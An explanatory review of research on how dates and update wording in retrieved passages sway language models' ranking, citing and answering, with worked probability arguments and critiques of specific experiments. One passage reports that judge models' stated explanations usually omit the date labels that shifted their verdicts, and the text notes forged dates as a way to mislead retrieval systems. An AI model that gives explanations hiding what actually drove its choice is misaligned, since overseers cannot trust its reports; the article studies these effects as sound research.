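# How publication dates and "updated" wording affect which retrieved passages language models believe

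## Dates in retrieved text and the weight they deserve

Many systems built on language models answer questions from documents they fetch when asked. The retrieved text often includes date cues or update wording. A *date cue* is any date that the model receives with a passage, such as "Published on: 2025/01/01". *Update wording* is any phrase that presents a claim as new, or a rival claim as outdated, with or without a date. Both matter most when two passages contradict each other, because the model then needs a basis for choosing between them. Often the newer passage is right because the world has changed since the older one appeared. But sometimes nothing has changed, and the newer passage contains a mistake or somebody has put a false date on an invented claim.

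These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question after receiving passages found by a search. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis et al. (2020) joined a trained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and reported more specific and factual text than a comparable model produced without retrieval. RAG is attractive for facts that change because an operator can replace a document in an index far more easily than retrain a model. But an index also keeps old documents, so a search for current information may return several versions of the same fact from different dates.

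### Where a date enters the process

RAG has three steps: search, reranking and answering. The search step compares the question with the stored texts and returns perhaps a hundred candidates. Ordinary search programs score candidates by shared words or similar meaning, so two versions of the same page get almost identical scores. Designers can account for age by lowering the scores of older documents. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the harm that outdated text does, lowered each document's score along a bell-shaped curve as it aged. *Chronofy* (2026) uses exponential decay instead. It calculates a fact's validity as its initial quality multiplied by exp(−β × age). β differs by type of fact, so the validity of a team roster can fall within months while that of a birthplace hardly falls at all. *Chronofy* also caps confidence in the final answer at the validity of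 the weakest fact behind it.

A *reranker* is a model that reorders retrieved passages before the system writes an answer, and language models increasingly do this job. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup. The prompt contains the question and a batch of numbered passages (ten in this paper), and the model returns the numbers in order of relevance. The batches overlap, so a passage from the bottom of the list can move up. If a passage opens with a publication date, the model ranks the date along with the rest of the text, even though the instruction mentions only relevance.

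Other designs keep the date out of the model's hands and add a freshness score by arithmetic. The order of operations then matters. As *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) points out, a search that passes on only a few close matches can discard the newest relevant item before its date counts for anything. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, accept the same limit and start from a large pool of candidates. Their final score is

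(1 − α) × similarity + α × temporal fit,

where α rises if the question names a time, and rises further if it names the time precisely. A question about the rules in March 2023 therefore leans heavily on dates. The weakness is that α depends on the wording of the question and not on how fast its answer changes. "Which team does he play for?" names no time at all, yet an old answer to it is quite likely to be wrong.

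In the answering step, the best passages go into the prompt from which the model writes its reply. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) presents FreshPrompt, a method that formats each search result as a block with its source, date, title, snippet and highlighted words. A few worked examples at the top of the prompt show the model how to reason towards the most relevant and up-to-date result. Ouyang and colleagues went further by giving the model the current date, attaching a "Last Modified Time" to every document and telling the model to prioritize the most current information. Because that instruction tells the model to prefer newer text, answers that follow it are weak evidence of how the model would respond to the dates alone.

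### Four kinds of date

Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, give an example that separates the dates well. A Wikipedia revision of 30 August 2024 lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, while a revision of 8 July 2025 lists him with the Boston Bruins.

Those two days are *publication dates*, the dates a page gives for when it was published or last changed. They are weaker evidence than they look, because most updates to web pages are minor, as Fang and colleagues note. Fixing a typo or changing the layout resets the "last updated" line just as adding a new fact does. A page about Harris could show a date in late July 2025 and still name Columbus if its last editor had only fixed the spelling.

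The *collection date* is the day on which a system fetched its copy. Suppose a crawler copied the August 2024 revision from an old mirror site on 16 July 2025. The collection date is later than the publication date of the Boston revision, but the copied text still names Columbus. Some commercial crawling tools return collection dates along with the text. Oh and colleagues tested whether these timestamps can change a model's answer.

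The *question date* is the date for which someone wants the answer, usually today unless the question names another time. The right answer is Boston for 16 July 2025 but Columbus for 1 September 2024. A system that always followed the newest page would get the 2024 answer wrong even if it had retrieved both pages.

The *validity boundary*, the date on which a statement stopped applying, determines which of the two answers is correct. For "Harris plays for Columbus", it fell in early July 2025. Neither page states that date, which lies somewhere between their publication dates but not between their collection dates. After the boundary, the Columbus statement is *superseded*, meaning that it was once correct but a later fact has replaced it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) uses the term "temporal applicability" for whether a document still applies at the time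 asked about. The same text can be correct for one question date and outdated for another.

A passage's age can be unrelated to its validity. Ahmed and colleagues cite the doctrine that American courts should defer to federal agencies, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024 after four decades. In 2023, a commentary from 1990 was as reliable as one from 2022 on whether the doctrine was in force, and both became outdated on the day of the ruling. A rule change may also apply only to some people. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, university students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation rules, so the older document remains correct for them.

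Nam and colleagues handle such cases by giving each clause an interval of validity. The distance between question and clause is zero if the time asked about lies inside the interval, and otherwise grows with the gap to the nearer end. If a document gives no interval, their method uses the date the document entered the database. This is a fair substitute in an archive that stores each amendment on the day it is issued, but in a collection of crawled web pages it would be the date of crawling, which does not show when the text changed.

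### Two other things called recency

Researchers also use "recency" to mean how close a passage is to the end of the prompt. The two meanings are easy to confuse because some systems combine them. FreshPrompt, for example, sorts its results from oldest to newest, so the passage with the latest date also comes last. Vu and colleagues partly separated the two in April 2023 by giving GPT-4 snippets without dates or sources and varying only their order. Under strict grading, GPT-4 answered 74.8% of questions correctly with chronological order, 74.0% with Google's own order (top results last) and 72.4% with random order. Any difference therefore came from position, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores was twelve questions out of 500.

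Newer models depend less on where a passage appears in the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one document containing the answer among nineteen without it and varied its position. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Position barely affected models that reason at length before answering. The "lost in the middle" effect, in which models overlooked material halfway through a long prompt, has largely faded for big models. But no other document in this test gave a conflicting answer, and a model that can find a fact anywhere in the prompt may still be influenced by order when two passages conflict. Ouyang and colleagues tested older models (Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on conflicting passages and found that reversing the order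 of the same dated texts changed the scores. A sound experiment on dates therefore has to control for order, as Oh and colleagues did by showing every pair of revisions in both orders.

The other meaning concerns the order in which a model learned facts during training. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that this order leaves a trace in the model's internal activations. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on six successive sets of facts about people whose names they had replaced with made-up aliases. A simple classifier reading the activations could then tell aliases in the first set from those in the sixth with about 90% accuracy. When they trained the model on an early set again, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, all small by present standards. The trace might matter when a retrieved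 passage contradicts what a model has learned, but it reflects training order rather than calendar time, so the contents of an 1890 encyclopaedia would appear most recent if the model learned them last.

### How fast answers change

How much a date can help depends on how quickly the answer to a question changes. Vu and colleagues built FreshQA around this idea and sorted its 600 questions into four classes.

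| Class | What happens to the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | It almost never changes | Which breed of dog was Elizabeth II famous for keeping? |
| Slow-changing | It typically changes over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? |
| Fast-changing | It typically changes within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently? |
| False-premise | The question rests on a mistake | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (He was not allowed to play.) |

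Only three of these classes describe how quickly an answer changes. False-premise questions test whether a model objects to the premise, and a question can leave that class if its premise becomes true. For example, a question about how long an unmarried man has been married becomes fast-changing if he marries. The fast-changing class is also limited, because Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

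The label "never-changing" means that an answer will not change in the future, but the answer may have been different in the past. Another example in that class asks whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. The answer became yes in 2023 and will stay yes. A page from 2020 that said no was correct when it appeared, so two passages may disagree because one was written before the change and the other after it.

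The classes predict difficulty well. Without search, GPT-4 answered 64.3% of never-changing questions correctly in 2023, against 4.0% of slow-changing and 12.0% of fast-changing ones. FreshPrompt raised these figures to 94.4%, 77.6% and 59.2%. Later benchmarks use the same classes. In *SealQA* (2025), OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort, with ChatGPT's built-in search, answered 39.2% of never-changing questions correctly and 17.2% of fast-changing ones. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) draws most of its 144 test questions from the fast-changing classes of these two sets.

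A deployed system has to work out a question's class itself, because the question comes without a label. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this with a simpler division into "evergreen" and "mutable" questions, which merges the slow and fast classes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.64, GPT-4.1, the newest model tested, scored 0.81, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88, and a small classifier they trained for the purpose scored 0.91. Their examples also show how irregular change can be. The host city of the next Winter Olympics changes on schedule, but few people could have predicted when South Africa would replace Nigeria as Africa's largest economy.

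Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained models to predict how long a fact stays true, rather than assign it to a class. To judge how long an answer about LeBron James's team will stay correct, a model has to know that he is a basketball player and that basketball players often change teams every few years. For time-dependent facts from real search queries, the predictions fell within three years of the actual duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average.

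### When a preference becomes a bias

A *recency preference* is a tendency to rank a passage higher or believe it more because it looks newer. It becomes a *recency bias* when it is stronger than the date justifies for the question asked. Fang and colleagues use "recency bias" more broadly, for any systematic promotion of passages with newer dates. The narrower definition requires a standard for how strong a preference the date justifies, and elementary probability provides one.

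Take two passages that conflict, and a question about the present, shortly after the date of the newer one. Let p be the chance that the fact changed between the two dates. Let e_n and e_o be the chances that the newer and the older source got the fact wrong at the time of writing. If the newer passage is right, which has probability 1 − e_n, the older one must be wrong today. Either it was right once and the fact has changed, with probability p(1 − e_o), or it was wrong from the start, with probability e_o. For the older passage to be right, its source must have been correct, the fact must have stayed the same and the newer source must have made an error. Leaving aside cases where both are wrong, the odds in favour of the newer passage are

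(1 − e_n) × (p(1 − e_o) + e_o) / (e_n × (1 − e_o) × (1 − p)).

If q stands for p(1 − e_o) + e_o, the chance that the older passage is wrong by now, the odds become (1 − e_n)/e_n multiplied by q/(1 − q). They favour the newer passage exactly when e_n is smaller than q, so the newer passage deserves the preference as long as it is less likely to be wrong than the older one is by now.

Suppose both sources err 5% of the time. If the fact never changes, p is zero and the odds are even, so the date deserves no weight. If the fact changes on average 0.1 times a year and the passages are two years apart, p is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 0.18, and the newer passage is right about 84% of the time. If the newer source's error rate rises to 50%, as it might with forgery, that figure drops to about 22%, and the older passage is more likely to be right.

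| Changes a year | p over two years | Newer passage right, both sources 5% wrong | Newer passage right, newer source 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 84% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 99% | 87% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the error rates in the table and real facts do not change at a constant rate. A hockey player, for example, is far more likely to change teams in July than in December. If Harris changed teams once every three years on average, the ten months between the two revisions would give the Boston page about an 88% chance of being right. The calculation also assumes that the two sources err independently, and it leaves out the cases where both passages are wrong. Leaving them out makes little difference in most of the table, but in the bottom right corner both passages are wrong nearly half the time, and counting those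 cases lowers the newer passage's chance of being right from 87% to about 47%.

Zhang and Choi provide some evidence on p. They used a set of questions with time-dependent answers, 48% of which changed between 2018 and 2021. With a p of 0.48 and the same 5% error rates, the newer of two conflicting passages would be right about 95% of the time. They also tested the trade-off on an older question-answering system that could draw on Wikipedia as of 2018 or as of 2021. When they chose between the two answers by predicting how long each would stay true, the system used the 2021 text for 45% of questions and was right on 19.3% of all questions. Always using the 2021 text gave 19.6%, so adjusting the weight of the date to each fact did no better than preferring the newer text. The formula predicts roughly this result for two snapshots of one encyclopaedia, because the newer copy is no less reliable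 than the older.

On the open web, the newer source's error rate, e_n, is much harder to know. Research on "truth discovery", which predates language models, reconciles conflicting claims by estimating how reliable each source is. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes work that scores a source's accuracy separately from its freshness, meaning how often it supplies updates. It also notes that these methods may fail to judge a source that has contributed only one or two claims. A page created last week is often such a source, so e_n may be least certain for the pages with the most recent dates.

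A model that has to give one answer does best by following the newer passage whenever it is more likely to be right. If the newer passage is right 84% of the time, always choosing it is therefore no sign of bias, though 99% confidence in each answer would be. The clearest test for bias uses facts that do not change and two equally reliable sources. Swapping the dates of the two passages should not change the model's answer.

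## Experiments that add a date to a passage and watch its rank

In September 2025, Fang and colleagues published a test of how invented dates affect a reranker's results. They took 53 queries from a 2021 collection and 76 from a 2022 collection, both built for TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. A keyword search retrieved 100 passages for each query. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 then ranked the passages: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

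Each model ranked the passages twice, the first time without dates. For the second ranking, Fang and colleagues put a publication date in front of every passage, giving later dates to the passages that the model had ranked lower. The passage in 100th place received 1 January 2025, the one above it 1 January 2024, and so on up to first place, which received 1 January 1926. A model that ranked only by date, newest first, would reverse its original list.

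### Measures and results

*Rank shift* is the number of places a passage moves, up or down. Fang and colleagues averaged it over the 100 passages and then over the queries, and also recorded the largest single move. *Year shift* is the mean invented year of the top ten passages (or 20, 30 or 50) after the second run, minus the mean before it. A positive year shift means the top passages have newer dates on average than before.

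The *reversal rate* comes from a smaller experiment with the four open models and the 2021 queries. It uses pairs of passages that human assessors had given the same relevance grade, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The model first picks the more relevant passage in each pair. The chosen passage then receives the date 1 January 1980, the other receives 1 January 2025, and the model picks again. The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the choice changes.

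| Model | Mean rank shift | Largest move | Top-10 year shift | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.6 / 3.8 | 95 / 85 | 3.24 / 2.97 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 / 2.3 | 69 / 86 | 1.32 / 1.86 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 / 2.0 | 70 / 79 | 1.30 / 1.40 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 / 5.3 | 93 / 89 | 3.91 / 4.78 | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 / 2.4 | 82 / 83 | 2.80 / 2.18 | 21.0% |
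| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.5 / 3.7 | 61 / 81 | 2.05 / 2.79 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.9 / 2.3 | 77 / 87 | 0.82 / 1.46 | 8.9% |

*Paired figures are for the 2021 and 2022 queries.*

The top ten became newer for every model, by 0.82 to 4.78 years. One passage in a GPT-3.5-turbo list moved 95 places. Larger models were usually steadier than smaller ones from the same company, but among highly relevant pairs (grade 2), Llama 3 70B reversed 29.6% of its choices and the 8B version 23.7%. Qwen2.5 7B reversed fewer choices than Llama 3 70B at every relevance grade, despite having a tenth of the parameters.

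### What a shift of 4.78 years means

Neighbouring passages in the list are one year apart by construction, so years and ranks are the same unit. The passage at rank r carries the year 1925 + r, and the original top ten have a mean rank of 5.5. The year shift for the top ten is therefore

(mean original rank of the new top ten) − 5.5.

For Llama 3 8B on the 2022 queries, the passages in the new top ten had originally ranked an average of 4.78 places lower. The maximum possible shift is 90 places, if the list turned over completely, and a random shuffle would give 45. In a single list, one passage climbing from rank 58 and pushing out the tenth would produce a shift of 4.8. The shift's size in years is also arbitrary, because it depends on how far apart Fang and colleagues spaced the dates. With dates a month apart, the same reordering would have counted as a shift of about 0.4 years.

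A more serious problem is that the top ten start with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moves up into the top ten raises the group's mean year, whatever the reason for the move. Fang and colleagues report that every top-ten shift is significantly above zero, but a model that reshuffled the list without regard to date would pass the same test. It would also produce a positive mean rank shift, because that measure ignores direction and cannot be negative.

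Some reshuffling would probably have happened without any dates. Fang and colleagues describe starting the second run from the list that the first had produced. Only the best few passages in each batch of ten move on to the next, so a single run can leave good passages low in the list. A second run on unchanged text might move some of them up. The extra line of text, regardless of its content, could also change the order of passages that the model ranks nearly equally. Fang and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most random variation between identical prompts but does not prevent either effect.

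A date can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to a preference for newer text. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) changed only the current date in nine recent models' system prompts, the hidden instructions that come before a user's question. Performance varied by up to 6% on multiple-choice questions and 14% on mathematical reasoning, more than it did when batch size or numerical precision changed. The answer to a mathematics problem does not depend on the date, so these changes look like sensitivity to wording.

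Llama models may be especially sensitive to dates. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to compare answers that six models gave to the same instructions under different system-prompt dates. GPT-5.4 preferred the answer given under the baseline date to the one given under a date chosen by optimisation in 83% of decisive comparisons for Llama-3.2-3B and 85% for Llama-3.1-8B. For the other four models, the figure was between 38% and 61%, with no significant preference. Llama 3 8B, which showed the largest shift in the ranking experiment, is closely related to these two Llama models, so general fragility may explain part of its result.

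### Which results survive

Fang and colleagues also divided each list into ten groups of ten. For Llama 3 8B on the 2022 queries, the first group became 4.78 years newer, the second became 0.77 years newer, the fifth hardly changed, and the last became 1.97 years older. They compare this pattern to a seesaw, and it appears in all seven models and both collections.

A recency preference would produce this pattern, but so would undirected reshuffling. No passage leaves the list, so the shifts of the ten groups always add up to zero, and if the top of the list becomes newer, the rest must become older overall. Only 14 passages stand above rank 15 and 85 stand below it, so a passage that moves into rank 15 at random has probably come from below and carries a newer date. The batches could explain why the shifts are uneven, with a large gain at the top and small losses spread over the lower half.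 They normally run from the bottom of the list to the top, so a passage can rise through many of them but can fall at most nine places.

The differences between models are more reliable. All seven were tested with the same arrangement of dates, so the table is a fair guide to how much each model's order changes when dates appear. The year shifts also add information that the rank shifts don't provide. On the 2021 queries, Qwen2.5 7B moved passages further on average than Llama 3 70B did (3.5 places against 2.6), yet its top ten became newer by less (2.05 years against 2.80). It remains unclear how much of each model's figure is due to the content of the dates.

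The reversal rates similarly don't separate the effect of the date from the effect of adding any text. The model's first choice always received the old date, so every flip counts as a flip towards the newer passage, including any that a neutral line of text would have caused. The experiment could also miss an effect, because Fang and colleagues kept the two passages in the same order. A model that tends to choose passage A regardless of content will seldom flip, so it will look robust.

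Two further runs would settle most of this, and the paper describes neither. In one, every passage would carry the same date, to measure how much a second pass and an extra line of text reshuffle the list. In the other, the order of the dates would be reversed, so that the first passage had the newest date. A model biased toward newer passages should then change its top ten less than it does with identical dates, while a model that is merely unstable should change the list about equally in both runs.

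Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, used this kind of baseline for a different cue. They showed models product descriptions with the brand names hidden or visible, and compared the resulting change in the top three with the change between two identical prompts. Showing the names changed the top three 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did for GPT-5.4 nano, and 3.3 times as much for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Repetition alone had a considerable effect, with two rankings from identical prompts scoring 0.75 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.89 for Gemini on a scale where 1 means the same order.

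*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) directly separates the effect of a recency label from the effect of text order. Each prompt gives Google's Gemma 4 two blocks of text that recommend different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". One block is labelled "Recent" and the other "Stale". Each pair of words appears in four versions, which cover both block orders and both assignments of the labels. Averaging the model's preference across the four versions, with suitable plus and minus signs, isolates the label's effect because the effects of order and any built-in preference for one of the words cancel out.

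The ranking experiment does not show whether adding dates made the lists worse, because none of its list measures uses the human relevance grades. Fang and colleagues also did not separate questions whose answers change over time from those whose answers stay the same. For a question about current tax rates, a model would be right to move a passage dated 1926 down the list.

### Swapped labels in a judging task

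The missing comparison has been made for a related task. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts. A sentence after the texts described one as written recently, in 2025, and the other as written a long time ago, in 1950. Each model judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. The measure is how often the model chose the first text when it was labelled 2025, minus how often it chose that text when it was labelled 1950. Taking the difference should largely cancel out instability unrelated to age.

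The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. All the reported shifts favoured the newer label. A shift of 30 percentage points means that the model's choice followed the newer label in at least 30 of 100 pairs. On the factual answers, the shifts were 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 for GPT-4o, 32 for Qwen3-235B and 37 for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 70B. On the stories, they ranged from 9 points for Gemini to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier test of two judges, reports the same shifts for GPT-4o (30 points on factual answers and 16 on stories) and slightly different ones for Gemini (16 and 4).

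The stories are a stricter test of bias than the factual answers. A judge has some reason to mark down a scientific explanation from 1950, since it may be out of date, but a short story doesn't become less accurate with age. Part of the effect on factual answers could therefore reflect a sensible guess, while Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point effect on stories is hard to justify.

These results make it likely that some of the movement in the ranking experiment was a real response to the dates, since GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B were tested in both studies. They do not show how much, because choosing the better of two complete answers differs from ordering a hundred passages by relevance, and because "a long time ago" is update wording as well as a date.

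### Dates and the first citation

*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026), by three employees of the software company Sprinklr, is the largest controlled test on retrieved text. It gave six models exactly two sources and recorded which one each answer cited first. The models received the sources as web search results, although no search took place. The sources were product reviews with fictional brand names, which GPT-4o had rewritten so that the two versions differed in only one respect. The experiment covered 18 such differences, three of them about dates.

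Each of the 18 differences had 80 scenarios. For 17 differences, every scenario was run with three wordings of the question, both orders of the sources and five repetitions, which makes 2,400 trials per model. The other difference was list position itself, which needed only one order and so had 1,200 trials per model. The total across six models was 252,000 trials. Showing both orders was essential because a source's place in the list had an enormous effect of its own.

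The results are odds ratios, adjusted for order, where 1 means no preference. A ratio of 14.4 means odds of 14.4 to 1, so in a typical scenario the model would cite the favoured source first about 94% of the time.

| Model | 2026 against 2019 | No date against 2019 | 2026 against no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | over 10,000 | 2.32 | 1.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 10,000 | 2.28 | 13.0 |
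| Kimi K2 Thinking | 68.7 | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4 | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1,494 | 1.55 | 3.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | over 10,000 | 1.48 | 1.99 |

When both reviews carried dates, all six models strongly favoured the one from 2026. Vishwakarma and colleagues list this among four factors with odds ratios above 100 in every model, but their table gives lower ratios for Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Nano. The very large ratios are best read as "almost always", because the statistical model cannot precisely estimate the strength of a preference that has hardly any exceptions.

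The two comparisons with an undated review gave much weaker results, and neither reached statistical significance in more than three of the six models. Dates seem to matter mainly when the model has two of them to compare. If a date added or subtracted a fixed amount of appeal, the values in the last two columns would multiply to roughly the value in the first. For GPT-5.2, the product is about 3, but the measured value is over 10,000. For GPT-5 Nano, the product is 1.5 and the measured value is 14.4. This check is rough because the columns come from separately fitted statistical models, but the gaps are far too large to be explained by rounding.

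The experiment has none of the ranking study's problems with direction, and its dates are plausible, but it only measures how dates break ties. The two reviews agreed on all facts, prices and specifications, so even a faint preference could decide nearly every trial. The odds ratio does not show how much relevance a model would give up for a newer date, because no trial compared a newer, weaker source with an older, better one. Because the reviews agreed, favouring the newer one did not affect the accuracy of the answer, only which publisher got the credit. Prices and products also change quickly, so a shopper would usually want the newer review anyway. The result therefore establishes a preference for recent sources but does not show that this preference is a bias.

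Martinez (2026) is similarly cautious in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies completed in July. Martinez rates the support for recent dates and prices as moderate, and only for time-sensitive or commercial queries, noting that a recent date may not help with a stable definition. Live search engines retrieve far more than two pages, and a preference for newer pages can also enter before the model reads any of them. Chen and Koudas found that GPT-5.4 nano added the current year to 23% of the search queries it wrote, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so for 2%.

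Nobody appears to have rerun the ranking experiment on models from 2026. The closest evidence on current models is about their answers, not their rankings. Oh and colleagues found that swapping collection dates strongly changed the answers of five open-weight models but had only small effects on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 when the passages came from Wikipedia. The figures for GPT-4o or Llama 3 may therefore not describe today's best models, although a model whose answers change little with a misleading collection date may still rank passages by publication date.

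### Where the preference might come from

The cause of this preference is unknown. Fang and colleagues suggest that models may learn it from their training text, but they do not rule out other causes. Their suggestion is plausible, since writers often treat the latest edition, guideline or version as the one to use. Marioriyad and colleagues name another possible cause, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Testing the same model before and after that stage would help to separate the two explanations, but neither team did this.

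The models' own explanations are a poor guide to whether a date influenced them. In the judging experiment, four of the six models never mentioned the date when explaining their choices between factual answers. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned it in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but in only 0% and 5% when judging the stories, even though the labels still shifted the verdicts by about 30 points.

Ahmed and colleagues traced how Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B use a question date to decide whether a document still applies. Some of the attention heads involved (components that pass information between parts of the text) also contribute to ordinary date comparisons and to comparisons of numbers with a threshold. A general comparison process would fit the citation results, where two dates had a much larger effect than one. It would explain how a model can tell which passage is newer, but not why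 the model favors that passage.

Part of the effect in the ranking experiment may come from implausible dates rather than age. The passages came from web pages, but about two thirds of those in each list carried dates from before the web existed. A model might rank a software passage dated 1950 lower because the date is absurd. The pair test has the same weakness, since its old date was always 1980. Implausible dates cannot explain the whole effect, though, because the product reviews from 2019 lost just as clearly.

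Recent material can also have an advantage that comes from outside the model. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) compared how models answered legal questions about dates before and after October 2014. Models scored significantly higher on the later questions, by 0.20 to 0.24 points, only when they could search the web, and the paper attributes the difference to web retrieval. The ranking and citation experiments rule out this explanation because they fixed the passages in advance.

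## Experiments that swap dates between two conflicting versions

Oh and colleagues (October 2026) used passages that disagree, unlike the product reviews in the citation experiment, which agreed on every fact. They showed models two revisions of the same Wikipedia page and asked about a detail that differs between them. Then they swapped the revisions' collection dates and changed nothing else. The swap should not change the answer, because a collection date records only when somebody fetched a copy.

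### One question, two assignments

The paper's worked example is again Jordan Harris's move from Columbus to Boston. The prompt contains a question about which team he plays for, a requested time of 16 July 2025, and two search results with the same title. Each result has a revision timestamp, a collection date and the text of the page's information box.

| | Older revision | Newer revision |
|---|---|---|
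| Revision timestamp | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Former teams | Montreal Canadiens | Montreal Canadiens, Columbus Blue Jackets |
| Collection date, first assignment | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date, second assignment | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The right answer is Boston under both assignments, and the prompt contains two pieces of evidence for it. The revision timestamps show that the Boston text is newer and already existed on 16 July, and the Boston text lists Columbus among Harris's former teams. Instructions at the top of the prompt explain both kinds of date and state that a page's fetch date may be later than its last revision.

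A collection date gives the latest date a text could have been written, since a copy cannot contain anything written after it was made. Diffbot's *Dates and Timestamps*, the documentation for a commercial web crawler, accordingly describes the crawl timestamp as the "maximum possible freshness" of the data. But the revision timestamps in this experiment already give the age of each text, so the collection dates add no information and should carry no weight.

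Oh and colleagues built the same kind of prompt for 595 Wikipedia pages, using questions and dated answers from the DynaQuest benchmark. They used a keyword search to choose up to four 1,000-character excerpts from each revision, without using the answers. They tested five open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, Phi-4, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen3.5-35B with its reasoning mode off. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched an accepted form of the benchmark's answer for the later date.

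Each model saw every pair in both orders, and the scores average the two. This precaution is necessary because order can affect which passage a model believes. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on contradictory passages and found a consistent bias towards the evidence presented earlier.

### How far the answers moved

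All five models did much worse when the older revision carried the question date. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Phi-4's from 51.0% to 3.7%. The models mostly switched to the outdated answer, and the share of answers that matched the older revision rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points. When Oh and colleagues repeated the swap on 128 other pages, accuracy fell by 38.3 to 53.1 points.

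The table shows the percentage-point change in correct answers when the date that matches the question (or is closer to it) moves from the newer revision to the older one.

| Model | Question day and next day | Question day and previous day | One and seven days after | Months after | Invented records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40.1 | −39.0 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −95.7 |
| Phi-4 | −47.3 | −29.0 | −30.8 | +2.3 | −94.5 |
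| Mistral Small 24B | −51.4 | −39.6 | −31.6 | +2.0 | −94.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −37.6 | −34.3 | −28.2 | +2.3 | −92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −48.8 | −32.2 | −38.9 | 0.0 | −92.2 |

*The columns cover 595, 497, 595, 128 and 128 items. The invented records use the question day and the next day.*

These figures compare a misleading date with a helpful one, so they overstate the harm a misleading date does by itself. When both revisions had the same collection date, Qwen2.5-72B answered 68.9% of questions correctly. Giving the question date to the older revision lowered its accuracy by about 44 points, and giving it to the newer one raised it by about 8. Phi-4 answered only 25.6% correctly when the dates were the same. Its accuracy fell 22 points with the misleading date and rose 27 with the helpful one.

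Each of the 128 invented records describes a change at a fictional organisation, such as a company moving its headquarters from one made-up city to another, so the models could not have been recalling facts from training. Given both versions and no collection dates, the five models named the current state in 96.9% to 100% of cases, so they could evidently use revision timestamps when there was no competing date. When the older version carried the question date, they were right in at most 7.4% of cases.

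The models lost more on the invented records than on the Wikipedia pages, partly because they started from a higher score. Phi-4, for example, lost about 93% of its correct answers on the Wikipedia pages and all of them on the invented records. The invented records also lack clues such as the list of former teams, and these clues may protect the models on some real pages. Oh and colleagues did not test whether they do.

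For the Wikipedia pages, "correct" means agreement with the benchmark, and some edits may have fixed an old mistake rather than recorded a change in the world. Official transaction notices confirm both of Harris's moves, but Oh and colleagues did not check every page this way. The invented records avoid this problem because the researchers decided what was true.

### Why "newest wins" does not explain it

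The tested models did worse under the second assignment, where the Boston page has both the later revision timestamp and the later collection date. A model that always believed the most recently revised text would answer Boston under both assignments, so the swap would have no effect. A model that always believed the most recently collected text would do worse under the first assignment, where the Columbus page has the later collection date.

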